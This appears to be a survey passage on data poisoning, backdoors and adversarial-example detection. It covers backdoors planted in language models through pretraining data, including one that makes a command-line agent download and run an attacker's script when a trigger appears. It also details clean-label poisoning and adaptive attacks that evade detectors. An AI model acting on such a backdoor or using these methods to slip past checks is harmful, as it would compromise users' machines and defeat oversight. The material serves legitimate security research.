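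The effect was measured by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 meant clearly degraded text. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Other experiments gave the same pattern. One backdoor made an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Another made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. In the Llama experiment, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples.

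Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, survives the later stages that teach a model to be helpful and safe. Their results therefore do not show that 250 web pages can compromise a commercial chatbot. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. They also tested only simple behaviours, and note that more complex ones might need more poison.

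### Backdoors in agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues tested both open questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). Their target was an agent, a language model that carries out tasks by issuing commands on the user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from an address the attacker controls. The attacker can change the script at any time, so one fixed command gives lasting access to the machine.

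They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained each model on clean data to follow instructions, respect safety preferences and use a command line. The poison came in two forms. Demonstrations were invented conversations in which an assistant saw the trigger and issued the command. Declarations were ordinary-looking documents, such as notes on a software change, that stated the rule as a fact.

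The researchers also compared two triggers. One was a string of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a computer at Anthropic. The table shows the share of prompts for which, after all the training, at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command.

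| Trigger and form of poison | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path, declarations | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string, declarations | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

For the largest model, demonstrations succeeded only 3.2% of the time with the file path and 0% with the rare string. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training overwrites the response pattern taught by demonstrations but does not correct the belief taught by declarations. The file-path backdoor also worked on paths absent from the poisoned data. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and they did about as well as clean models on standard tests.

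At 0.1%, this attack used about 100 million tokens of poison, compared with about 420,000 in 250 of the gibberish documents used by Souly and colleagues. With only 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command for 1.4% of prompts. That figure comes from a single training run, and results varied a lot between runs. At 0.1%, one run reached 20.0%, while the average of three was 10.5%. So a small, fixed number of documents has not yet produced a reliable backdoor of this more complex kind.

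Success rose with model size in every comparison, but the largest model was far smaller than leading commercial ones. The tests also left out a stage that many developers now add between pretraining and later training, when they train the model on more high-quality text.

Filtering the training data is difficult because the declarations look like ordinary technical writing. Hu and colleagues think it is more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, limit what the agent can access and ask a person to approve risky actions. These measures could stop a fixed download command, but a backdoor that made a coding agent write subtly insecure software would be harder to catch. They did not test whether poisoned pretraining data can plant such a backdoor.

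## Can correctly labelled training data still do harm?

Most backdoor attacks on image classifiers in 2017 used training images with wrong labels, such as a stop sign labelled as a speed limit sign. Someone who checks the data by looking at it can find these. In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned example has a label that looks correct to a person. The attacker doesn't need to control the labelling, and can post images online and wait for someone to collect and label them.

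Many clean-label attacks also use no trigger. They make the trained model misclassify one particular input, the target, without altering it. This suits an attacker who cannot change the target, such as a company that wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails.

### Training inside an optimisation

Because every change to the training data also changes the model, a poisoning attacker faces one optimisation problem inside another:

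choose P to minimise L( θ*(P), t, y′ )

where θ*(P) is the θ that minimises the training loss on D ∪ P

D is the clean data, P the poisoned examples, t the target, and y′ the wrong label the attacker wants for t. The inner problem is ordinary training, and the outer problem is the attack.

To improve P with a gradient, the attacker must know how the final weights would shift if one pixel of a poisoned image changed. For simple models such as logistic regression, training ends at a single lowest point of the loss, and the attacker can calculate how that point moves. The calculation uses the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of weights. The Hessian of a small digit network with 450,000 weights has about 200 billion entries. Deep networks also have no single lowest point, and their final weights depend on random starting values.

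Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, approximated the answer with a tool from statistics. If δ is a small change to one training image z, then

change in the target's loss ≈ −(1/n) · ∇θL(t)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ₓ∇θL(z) · δ

where n is the number of training images and H the Hessian. From right to left, the terms give the effect of δ on the training gradient, the resulting shift in the weights, and the effect of that shift on the target's loss. They avoided building H by computing only its products with single vectors.

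Koh and Liang tested this on Inception v3, retraining only its last layer on 1,800 photographs to tell dogs from fish. The attack changed the training photographs slightly in the direction that most raised the loss on a target test image, retrained the layer, and repeated this 100 times. Altering one training photograph flipped the prediction for 57% of 591 test images. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. The changes were too small to see and disappeared when pixel values were rounded to the 0-to-255 scale, so saving the photographs as ordinary image files would have erased them. They expected the attack to be harder with more training data.

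Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, stopped training after 60 to 200 steps instead of assuming that it reaches a minimum. They then worked backwards through those steps to find how the poison had affected the result. Storing the weights from every step would take too much memory, so the method recomputes them by undoing one update at a time.

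Their poisoned examples started with flipped labels, so this was not a clean-label attack, and the aim was mostly to cause as many errors as possible. In spam filtering with 100 training emails, poisoning 15% of the data raised the error of two linear models to as much as 30%. On MNIST, poisoning less than 4% of the data raised the share of 8s that logistic regression misread from about 20% to 50%. Ten poisoned digits among 1,000 raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3% but hardly affected a convolutional network. The researchers thought that deep networks might be more resilient, though they based this on one small experiment.

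### Poison Frogs

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, replaced the two-level problem with a shortcut called feature collision. The attacker knows the network's weights but not its training data, and computes

p = the x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β · ‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of features the network computes just before its last layer, t is the target, and b is the base, an ordinary image from the class the attacker wants the network to assign to the target. The first term pulls the poison's features towards the target's. The second keeps the poison's pixels close to the base's, so a person still gives it the base's label, and β sets the balance between the two terms.

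Suppose the attacker wants the network to call a certain fish a dog. The attacker makes the poison from a photograph of a dog. Each round, the attacker takes a gradient step that brings the picture's features closer to those of the fish, then moves the pixels part of the way back to the original. After up to 1,000 rounds, the picture still looks like the dog, and a person labels it "dog", but its features almost match those of the fish. When the owner retrains the last layer, the border between the classes has to shift to put the poison on the dog side. The fish ends up there too because it lies next to the poison in feature space.

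Shafahi and colleagues tried this on the same dog-and-fish task as Koh and Liang, with a different target each time. Adding a single poison worked in all 1,099 trials, and the network gave the target the wrong label with a median confidence of 99.6%. Accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2% on average. The border between the two classes turned by an average of 23 degrees. The attack succeeded every time partly because the layer had 2,048 weights for 1,801 training images, so it could always fit the poison.

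A single poisoned image failed when the model's owner retrained every layer. In tests with aeroplanes as targets and frogs as bases, the early layers adjusted so that the poison's features moved back among those of the frogs. The decision boundary hardly moved, and the model still classified the target as an aeroplane. To keep the poison's features close to the target's, Shafahi and colleagues adapted the blending that Chen and colleagues had used for triggers. They mixed a faint copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into each base image before optimising it.

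The attack also used about 50 poisons, each made from a different base. The network could no longer easily separate all of them from the target, so training pulled the target's features towards the base class. With 50 poisons, the attack made a CIFAR-10 network label a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. It succeeded 70% of the time against aeroplanes that the network had classified with low confidence, compared with 53% for randomly chosen aeroplanes. In one case examined closely, leaving out the blending, the variety of bases or the optimisation made the attack fail.

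The network in these tests started from weights already trained on clean data. The blending also weakens the claim that the images look normal. Shafahi and colleagues thought an unsuspecting person would still label the images as frogs, but admitted that some did not look clean.

### Poisoning tweets and reputation records

StingRay, the poisoning attack that Suciu and colleagues used to test their FAIL framework, is similar but also works on data other than images. The attacker picks training examples that already have the desired label and resemble the target, then copies some of the target's features into them. The attacker discards any poisoned example that would noticeably reduce the model's accuracy by itself.

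One target was a system that predicts from Twitter posts which software flaws criminals will exploit. The attacker cannot add flaws to the public database, but can post tweets about harmless ones, using words typical of tweets about the flaw they plan to exploit. The system then learns to associate these words with harmless flaws. This worked only 6% of the time, because many features came from sources the attacker could not change. Against a predictor of corporate data breaches, the attack succeeded 5% of the time when the attacker could influence few features and 63% of the time when they could influence more.

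In malware detection, antivirus programs usually supply the labels. Suciu and colleagues altered Android apps and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many such programs. Of the 11,847 apps made from harmless ones, 89% were still labelled harmless.

An older defence, Reject on Negative Impact, removes training examples that reduce a model's accuracy. It stopped none of the attacks on the malware detector, because each poison did little damage alone. A version given the app that the detector had misjudged stopped 15% of them. For images, StingRay needed far more control over training than Poison Frogs did. Shafahi and colleagues point out that StingRay's poisons had to make up at least 12.5% of every batch of images used to update the network.

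### Backdoors with correct labels

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed that a defender could easily find mislabelled images like those in BadNets. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used its loss to rank a CIFAR-10 training set that contained 100 poisoned images. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, and a person could see that their labels were wrong.

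Simply adding the trigger to correctly labelled images does not work well. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the images in the target class, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. A network can recognise a bird from its shape, so training does little to make it associate a pattern in the corner with "bird".

Turner and colleagues therefore made the birds harder to recognise before adding the trigger. One method used a generative network, which produces realistic pictures, to blend each image slightly towards another class. The other method, which worked better, used PGD on a separate model to alter each training image, then added the trigger and kept the correct label. The L2 budget was 300 on the 0-to-255 scale, a typical shift of about 5 per colour value. With only 75 poisoned images out of 50,000, the attack succeeded more than half the time for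 half of the classes, and clean accuracy did not noticeably change. When they removed the trigger from the poisoned training images, the loss on those images stayed high throughout training, so the network had learned to rely on the trigger for them.

Like Chen and colleagues before them, Turner and colleagues used a faint trigger in training and a bright one in the attack. When at least 300 images were poisoned and the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, the bright one worked almost every time.

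*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) states that clean-label backdoors generally need more poisoned data and succeed less often than those that use mislabelled data. One exception is *Narcissus* (2022), which reports a working backdoor made by poisoning 0.05% of the training set. Its attacker needs only some examples of the target class, whereas earlier clean-label methods relied on knowing the whole training set.

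Other methods also hide the trigger. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* uses feature collision to give ordinary-looking images the features of images that contain the trigger. The survey also describes poisoned sentences that contain none of the trigger's words. The false technical notes that Hu and colleagues used against language models in 2026 pose a related problem, because pretraining text has no separate label for a reviewer to check.

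### Poisoning an unknown network

Feature collision depends on knowing the network that computes the features. If the owner uses another network, two images that match in the attacker's copy may be far apart in the owner's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, loosened the requirement. Instead of making each poison match the target, they surround the target with several poisons in feature space:

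minimise the sum over i of ‖ φᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ φᵢ(pⱼ) ‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖²

with every cᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ cᵢⱼ = 1 for each i

φᵢ gives the features in surrogate network i, and pⱼ is poison j. The weights cᵢⱼ express the target as a mixture of the poisons. If the mixture is exact, any linear last layer that labels all the poisons "ship" must also label the target "ship". For example, suppose that "ship" leads "frog" by 1 for one poison and by 3 for another. If the target's features lie halfway between theirs, "ship" leads by 2 for the target. The target may lie anywhere among the poisons, which leaves more room for differences between networks.

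Zhu and colleagues put five poisoned ship images in a set of 500, and used 18 surrogates with six architectures. They switched off random neurons in the surrogates at each step to imitate a wider range of networks. When the owner retrained only the last layer, the attack succeeded about half the time or more on most networks, while feature collision never exceeded 50%. When the owner retrained all the layers, the attack almost always failed unless the poisons surrounded the target in several layers at once. It then succeeded over 60% of the time on architectures among the surrogates, but still transferred poorly to GoogLeNet. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) pushed the target towards the middle of the poisons, and reports a success rate about 50% higher on some networks.

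Both methods still assume that the owner starts from a trained network, because a network with random weights has no useful features to imitate. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, returned to the two-level problem and looked only two training steps ahead:

θ₁ = θ₀ − α · ∇θ L_train(D ∪ P; θ₀)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α · ∇θ L_train(D ∪ P; θ₁)

P ← P − η · ∇_P L( θ₂, t, y′ )

The third line changes the poison so that two steps of training on it lower the loss for the wrong label. Poison made with a single surrogate would be too specific to that network's current weights. To make the poison work at any stage of training, Huang and colleagues averaged the loss over 24 networks at different stages. The networks kept training on clean data between updates to the poison, and each restarted from new random weights when it finished.

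The researchers allowed pixel values to shift by up to 8/255 and colours to change slightly. With 500 poisoned images, 1% of CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded between 40% and 90% of the time on networks trained from scratch, depending on the architecture and the classes. Making the 500 poisons took about six hours on a graphics processor. They also uploaded poisoned data to Google's AutoML, which trains a model without revealing its design. With 0.5% poison, the resulting models gave the attacker's label just over 15% of the time.

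### How much depends on the test setup

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) objected in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that researchers had tested attacks with the same aim under different and often unrealistic conditions. They found that an attack's success depended heavily on the test setup and that existing methods might not work in realistic settings. They also built standard benchmarks for comparing attacks.

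Results from the attackers' own papers support this objection. The table compares feature collision with MetaPoison.

| How the owner trains | Attack | Poisoned images | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only, dogs and fish | Feature collision | 1 | 100% |
| All layers, from trained weights, CIFAR-10 | Feature collision with blending | 50 | About 60% |
| All layers, from trained weights, CIFAR-10 | MetaPoison | About 25 | 100% |
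| From scratch, CIFAR-10 | Feature collision | Every number tested | 0% |
| From scratch, CIFAR-10 | MetaPoison | 500 | 40% to 90% |

Details of the training setup also affect how well these attacks work. Zhu and colleagues chose training settings that made the owner's network overfit its 500 images, which makes the poison more effective. Turner and colleagues found that a trigger in one corner became almost useless when the owner randomly cropped and flipped the training images, as most owners do. When they put the trigger in all four corners, cropping and flipping made the attack stronger. MetaPoison lost some of its effect under the same treatment but kept most of it. A low success rate under one setup may therefore only mean that the attacker has not yet adapted to it.

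### Guarantees against any poison

A certified defence puts a limit on the damage that any poison of a given size can do, including poison that nobody has invented yet. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang proposed one in 2017 for models such as linear classifiers. The defender first removes examples that lie too far from the rest of their class, then calculates

the maximum over P that passes the filter of [ the minimum over θ of the total loss on D ∪ P ]

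Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean examples alone cannot exceed this total. The argument requires training to find the true minimum, which nobody can ensure for a deep network. The limit can also be high enough to allow serious damage. Shafahi and colleagues cite the same work for the finding that 3% poison could reduce test accuracy by 11% even under strong defences. A limit on the average loss also does not rule out an attack like Poison Frogs, which changes one answer and leaves the average almost unchanged.

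Later certified defences protect individual predictions by voting. The defender splits the training data into separate parts by a fixed rule, trains one model on each part and takes the majority label. An added example, whatever its label, goes into only one part, so it can change only one vote and reduce the winner's lead by at most 2. If 250 models vote and "fish" beats "dog" by 150 to 60, adding 44 images cannot change the result.

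The drawback of this protection is that each model learns from little data. To withstand the 500 poisoned images that MetaPoison used, the defender would need more than 1,000 models, each trained on about 50 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. Souly and colleagues poisoned language models with 250 documents in 2025. To withstand that attack, the defender would need more than 500 models, each trained on less than 0.2% of the text.

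## Can adversarial inputs be detected?

Detecting an altered picture seems easier than labelling it correctly, because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong. The system can then refuse to answer, ask a person or do something safe. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) gives the example of a drone that flies home when it receives a suspicious input. An online service could also use a detector to find and ban attackers. By 2017 most attempts to make networks label adversarial examples correctly had failed, so many researchers turned to detection.

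### The cost of false alarms

A detector can miss an adversarial input or reject an ordinary one. Ordinary inputs usually far outnumber adversarial ones, so even a low false alarm rate can be a serious problem. Suppose a service receives a million images, 100 of them adversarial, and its detector catches 95% of the adversarial images and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 95 adversarial images and 9,999 ordinary ones.

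| | Adversarial images | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged images are adversarial, so a person checking them would look at about 106 images for every attack found. The false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01% for half of the flagged images to be adversarial.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful if it never raises a false alarm, but useless if it rejects many ordinary images. They recommend reporting, at a minimum, the share of attacks a detector catches at a false alarm rate of 1%.

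### Ten detectors and their signals

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on detecting adversarial inputs. Three of them use principal component analysis, which ranks the directions in a data set, called components, by how much the data varies along them. The first components account for most of the variation between images, and the last account for almost none.

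| Family | Proposed by | Signal or method |
|---|---|---|
| Second classifier | Grosse and colleagues | The classifier learns an extra class for adversarial examples |
| Second classifier | Gong and colleagues | A separate network learns to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones |
| Second classifier | Metzen and colleagues | A separate network examines the classifier's inner layers |
| Principal components | Hendrycks and Gimpel | Adversarial images make more use of the last components |
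| Principal components | Bhagoji and colleagues | The classifier uses only the first components, so changes to the others have no effect |
| Principal components | Li and Li | Simple classifiers examine the components of each inner layer |
| Statistical test | Grosse and colleagues | A set of images differs as a whole from a set of ordinary images |
| Statistical test | Feinman and colleagues | An image's features are unlike those of training images with the same label |
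| Randomness | Feinman and colleagues | The answer varies when neurons are switched off at random |
| Blurring | Li and Li | Blurring the image removes the perturbation |

Some of these signals came from the data set rather than from a general property of adversarial examples. MNIST digits are in the middle of the image, so the edge pixels are almost always black. An ordinary attack brightens some of them slightly, and this shows up in the last principal components, which mostly describe the edge. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector therefore works on MNIST if the attacker doesn't try to evade it. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between the components of adversarial and ordinary images.

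### Three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker has the classifier's weights but does not know that there is a detector.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector the owner uses and how the owner trained it, but lacks its weights and the exact training data. This attacker trains a copy and relies on transfer.
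- A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's weights.

Every detector should at least stop the first attacker, but six of the ten were much worse at this than people had believed. Several of the original papers had tested only weak attacks, such as the fast gradient sign method and JSMA. Metzen and colleagues' detector caught 99% of examples from those attacks. Against the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images. Li and Li's chain of classifiers wrongly rejected 92% of ordinary MNIST images and 98% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Grosse and colleagues' statistical test failed to distinguish 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images from ordinary ones.

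### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) contrasts it with a static attack, which uses existing methods without tailoring them to any defence. To evade a detector, the attacker adds the detector's score to the function that the attack optimises.

Carlini and Wagner did this by combining the classifier and the detector into one larger classifier, G. If the original has N classes, G has N + 1, and the extra class means "adversarial":

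G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N

G(x)_{N+1} = ( Z_D(x) + 1 ) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ

Z_F stands for the classifier's logits. Z_D is the detector's score, which is positive if the detector considers the image adversarial and negative otherwise. Suppose an attacker wants a picture of a fish labelled "dog" and has already raised the "dog" logit to 8, the highest of all. If the detector's score is 0.5, the extra class gets 1.5 × 8 = 12 and wins, so the attack has not succeeded yet. If further changes lower the detector's score to −0.25, the extra class gets 0.75 × 8 = 6 and "dog" wins. The classifier now says "dog" and the detector accepts the image. (This works as long as the highest logit is positive.)

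The attacker can then run the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on G. Multiplying by the highest logit keeps the extra score on roughly the same scale as the others, which avoids the problem that made cross-entropy a poor loss for the original attack.

The table shows results for five detectors. The last two columns give the average L2 distance between a perfect-knowledge attacker's adversarial images and the originals, first without the detector and then with it.

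| Detector | Result against a zero-knowledge attacker | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 98.5% caught on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, 70% caught with 40% false alarms | 2.05, 2.26 | Less than 5% larger |
| Separate network, image | 98% accuracy on MNIST; on CIFAR-10, 70% caught with 40% false alarms | 2.05, 2.31 | Less than 5% larger |
| Separate network, inner layers | 81% caught on CIFAR-10 with 28% false alarms | Not designed for MNIST | 0.169, 0.227 |
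| Unusual features | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | 2.05, 3.81 | No adaptive attack needed |
| Random neurons | 75% caught on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 2.05, 3.68 | About five times larger, at 1.1 |

Second classifiers gave the least protection. An attacker who can fool one network with a tiny change can usually fool two by making the change slightly larger. Keeping the detector's weights secret did not help. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks with the extra class, each on half of the data, and attacked one to fool the other. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than the same transfer attack needed without the defence.

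Blurring added no protection, because averaging each 3 × 3 block of pixels is the same as adding one more layer to the network. Carlini and Wagner attacked the network with this layer included and did not need a larger perturbation.

### The detector that held up best

Feinman and colleagues' second detector runs the classifier many times with different neurons switched off, a technique called dropout. It rejects the image if the answers vary too much:

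U(x) = average of ‖F_r(x)‖² − ‖ average of F_r(x) ‖²

F_r(x) is the list of probabilities from one random run. If every run gives the same probabilities, U is 0. With two classes, if half the runs give (1, 0) and half give (0, 1), the first term is 1 and the second is 0.5, so U is 0.5. In one test, Carlini and Wagner used a threshold of 0.02.

They first tried to evade this detector by building its score into G, as before, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. The uncertainty U depends on the probabilities rather than the logits, which again made it hard to balance the terms of the attack. So they dropped G, fixed several random choices of neurons, and averaged the usual loss over the resulting networks. If all of these networks label an image "dog", it will probably get the same label under other random choices, which makes U small. This attack succeeded 98% of the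 time.

Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken. The L2 distance of 1.1 on CIFAR-10 equals a typical shift of about 5 in each color value on the 0-to-255 scale, so people still could not see the change. But the attacker had to make examples that worked on networks whose random choices were unknown, which is about as hard as making examples that transfer between models.

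### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues' detector, feature squeezing, compares the classifier's answers before and after simplifying the image. They used three kinds of simplification:

- Reducing the colour depth rounds pixel values to fewer levels, which removes small changes to many pixels. At 1 bit, every pixel becomes black or white.
- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small neighbourhood, which removes large changes to a few pixels.
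- Non-local smoothing averages similar patches from different parts of the image.

The detector's score is the largest difference between the original probabilities g(x) and those for any simplified version:

score(x) = max over k of ‖ g(x) − g(squeezeₖ(x)) ‖₁

The right-hand side adds up the absolute differences, so the score ranges from 0 to 2. Suppose a classifier with two classes assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to a picture, and 0.2 and 0.8 to the smoothed version. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. This is above the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14, so the detector would reject the picture. Xu and colleagues set the thresholds using only ordinary images, aiming for a false alarm rate below 5%.

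In Xu and colleagues' tests with eleven static attacks, the detector caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet. It did worst against one of the simplest attacks, catching only 21% of fast-gradient examples on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues suspected that this attack's perturbations were too large for the simplification to remove. When they lowered the false alarm rate to 0.4% on MNIST and 1.28% on CIFAR-10 to compare their method with MagNet, detection fell to 79% and 62%.

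Warren He and colleagues attacked an early version of the detector adaptively. They could include its smoothing step in the attack because smoothing has a gradient, but rounding has none to follow, since a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. They left the rounded image out of the gradient calculation, restarted the search from several random points and kept only results that passed the whole detector. The attack succeeded on every image. The average L2 distance from the original images rose from 1.38 to 4.76 on MNIST and from 0.21 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the detector gave the adversarial images lower scores on average than the originals.

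Xu and colleagues replied that this attack could change any pixel by any amount. When they ran it on a better MNIST network with a much lower detection threshold, its untargeted success rate was 68%. When they also limited the change per pixel to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, the rate was 1%. They suggested varying the rounding threshold at random, which lowered the 68% rate to 17%, but an attack designed for several thresholds raised it back to 47%.

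This reply covers only MNIST, where rounding each pixel to black or white undoes most changes of up to 0.3. Colour photographs need many more levels, so rounding removes less. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (Sharma and Chen, 2018) showed that the final CIFAR-10 detector failed even against static attacks if they were tuned to make the classifier more confident in its mistake. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, κ controls this confidence, and Xu and colleagues had used a value of 10.

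| κ | Untargeted success on CIFAR-10 | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0.27 |
| 30 | 78% | 0.71 |
| 50 | 96% | 1.42 |
| 70 | 100% | 2.83 |

An image that lies well inside the wrong class tends to stay there after smoothing, so the model's probabilities before and after smoothing agree. A distance of 1.42 corresponds to a typical shift of about 6.5 per pixel value on the 0-to-255 scale, and Sharma and Chen judged the visible distortion minimal.

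He and colleagues also tested whether combining several weak detectors makes a stronger defense. On CIFAR-10 they combined the three detectors by Gong, Metzen and Feinman and their respective colleagues, rejecting an image if any detector flagged it. The attack used G again, with the highest of the three detector scores as Z_D. The average distance rose only from 0.11 to 0.18. Examples made to evade one detector often evaded another. Of those made to evade Gong and colleagues' detector, 96% also got past Feinman and colleagues', though only 21% of those made to evade Feinman and colleagues' detector got past Gong and colleagues'.

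### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, returned to the idea that an adversarial image has unusual features. They treated the features of each class as a cloud of points with its own centre μ_c. All the clouds have the same shape, described by a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The score is

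M(x) = max over c of [ −( f(x) − μ_c )ᵀ Σ⁻¹ ( f(x) − μ_c ) ]

where f(x) is the list of features for image x. The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from a centre relative to how widely the cloud spreads in that direction. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, one with a standard deviation of 10 and the other of 1. A point 10 units from the centre along the first feature has a squared distance of 1, which is normal. A point 10 units away along the second has a squared distance of 100 and looks very suspicious. Ordinary distance would treat the two points alike.

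The full detector computes this score at several layers and learns how much weight to give each from examples of ordinary and adversarial images. Lee and colleagues measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the detector scored between 91.6% and 99.9% against four attacks, mostly better than an earlier detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality. When trained only on fast-gradient examples, it still scored 93.9% against the Carlini-Wagner attack.

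But all four attacks were static. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) studied why the detector worked and again used four static attacks. It found that a simpler score that ignores the classes worked about as well.

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) attacked a simplified Mahalanobis detector directly. This version ignores correlations between features, so the result does not strictly apply to the original. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, every adversarial image that fooled the classifier also got past the detector. The AUROC was 0.55%, which means the adversarial images nearly always looked more normal to the detector than real images did. The attack kept improving the detector's score until the adversarial images were closer to a class centre than real images are.

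### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection is not much easier than correct classification if computing time does not matter. He considers a classifier that may also reject its input. It is robust on an image x, at distance ε, if it labels x itself correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. From any such detector one can build a classifier that never rejects anything and is robust at distance ε/2:

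1. Give the input x′ to the detector. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x′, search for any image within ε/2 of x′ that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

Suppose ε is 8/255 and an attacker has moved x by at most 4/255 to produce x′. If the detector accepts x′, the label is correct, because the detector is robust at that distance. If it rejects x′, the search in step 2 will find an accepted image, since x is within 4/255 of x′ and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from x. Since the detector accepted it, its label is also correct.

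The argument works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. It does not apply to adversarial patches, because the usual measure of a patch's size isn't such a distance. The argument resembles the standard result that a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The difficulty is step 2. Within 4/255 of a CIFAR-10 image, each of the 3,072 numbers can take up to nine values, so there are up to 9^3,072 images, a number with over 2,900 digits. The classifier exists, but this many images may make it far too slow to use. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a slow detector robust at ε.

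The result helps in judging published claims. A detector that handles 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at 8/255 implies a slow classifier with 90% accuracy at 4/255. Without extra training data, the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached about 79% at that distance. Tramèr checked 14 detectors in this way, and 12 implied classifiers far better than any known.

| Detector | Data and budget | Accuracy implied by the detector's results | Best known classifier at half the budget |
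|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 of 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |

None of these papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. Most tested only static attacks, which provide little evidence about the worst case.

This does not prove that good detectors are impossible. Someone might find a way to make classifiers more robust by giving them more computing time per input. Tramèr considers this unlikely, because the evidence suggests that robust classifiers lack training data, not computing power. Results for certified defences, which come with a proof of robustness, fit the theory closely. The best certified classifier reached 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

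### Detectors in 2026

Researchers now test detectors against adaptive attacks more often. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far use a second network, the verifier, as their detector. It also classifies the image, and the system rejects the image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the first network's label. The researchers repeatedly train the verifier on examples designed to fool both networks, a form of adversarial training.

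The table shows how often adversarial images that fooled the classifier also got past the detector when it rejected about 5% of ordinary images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and STL-10 contains photographs in ten classes.

| Data set | Verifier, L-infinity of 8/255 | Verifier, L2 of 3.0 | Simplified Mahalanobis, L-infinity of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57.2% | 95.6% | 100% |
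| SVHN | 56.9% | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| STL-10 | 51.3% | 37.6% | 99.7% |

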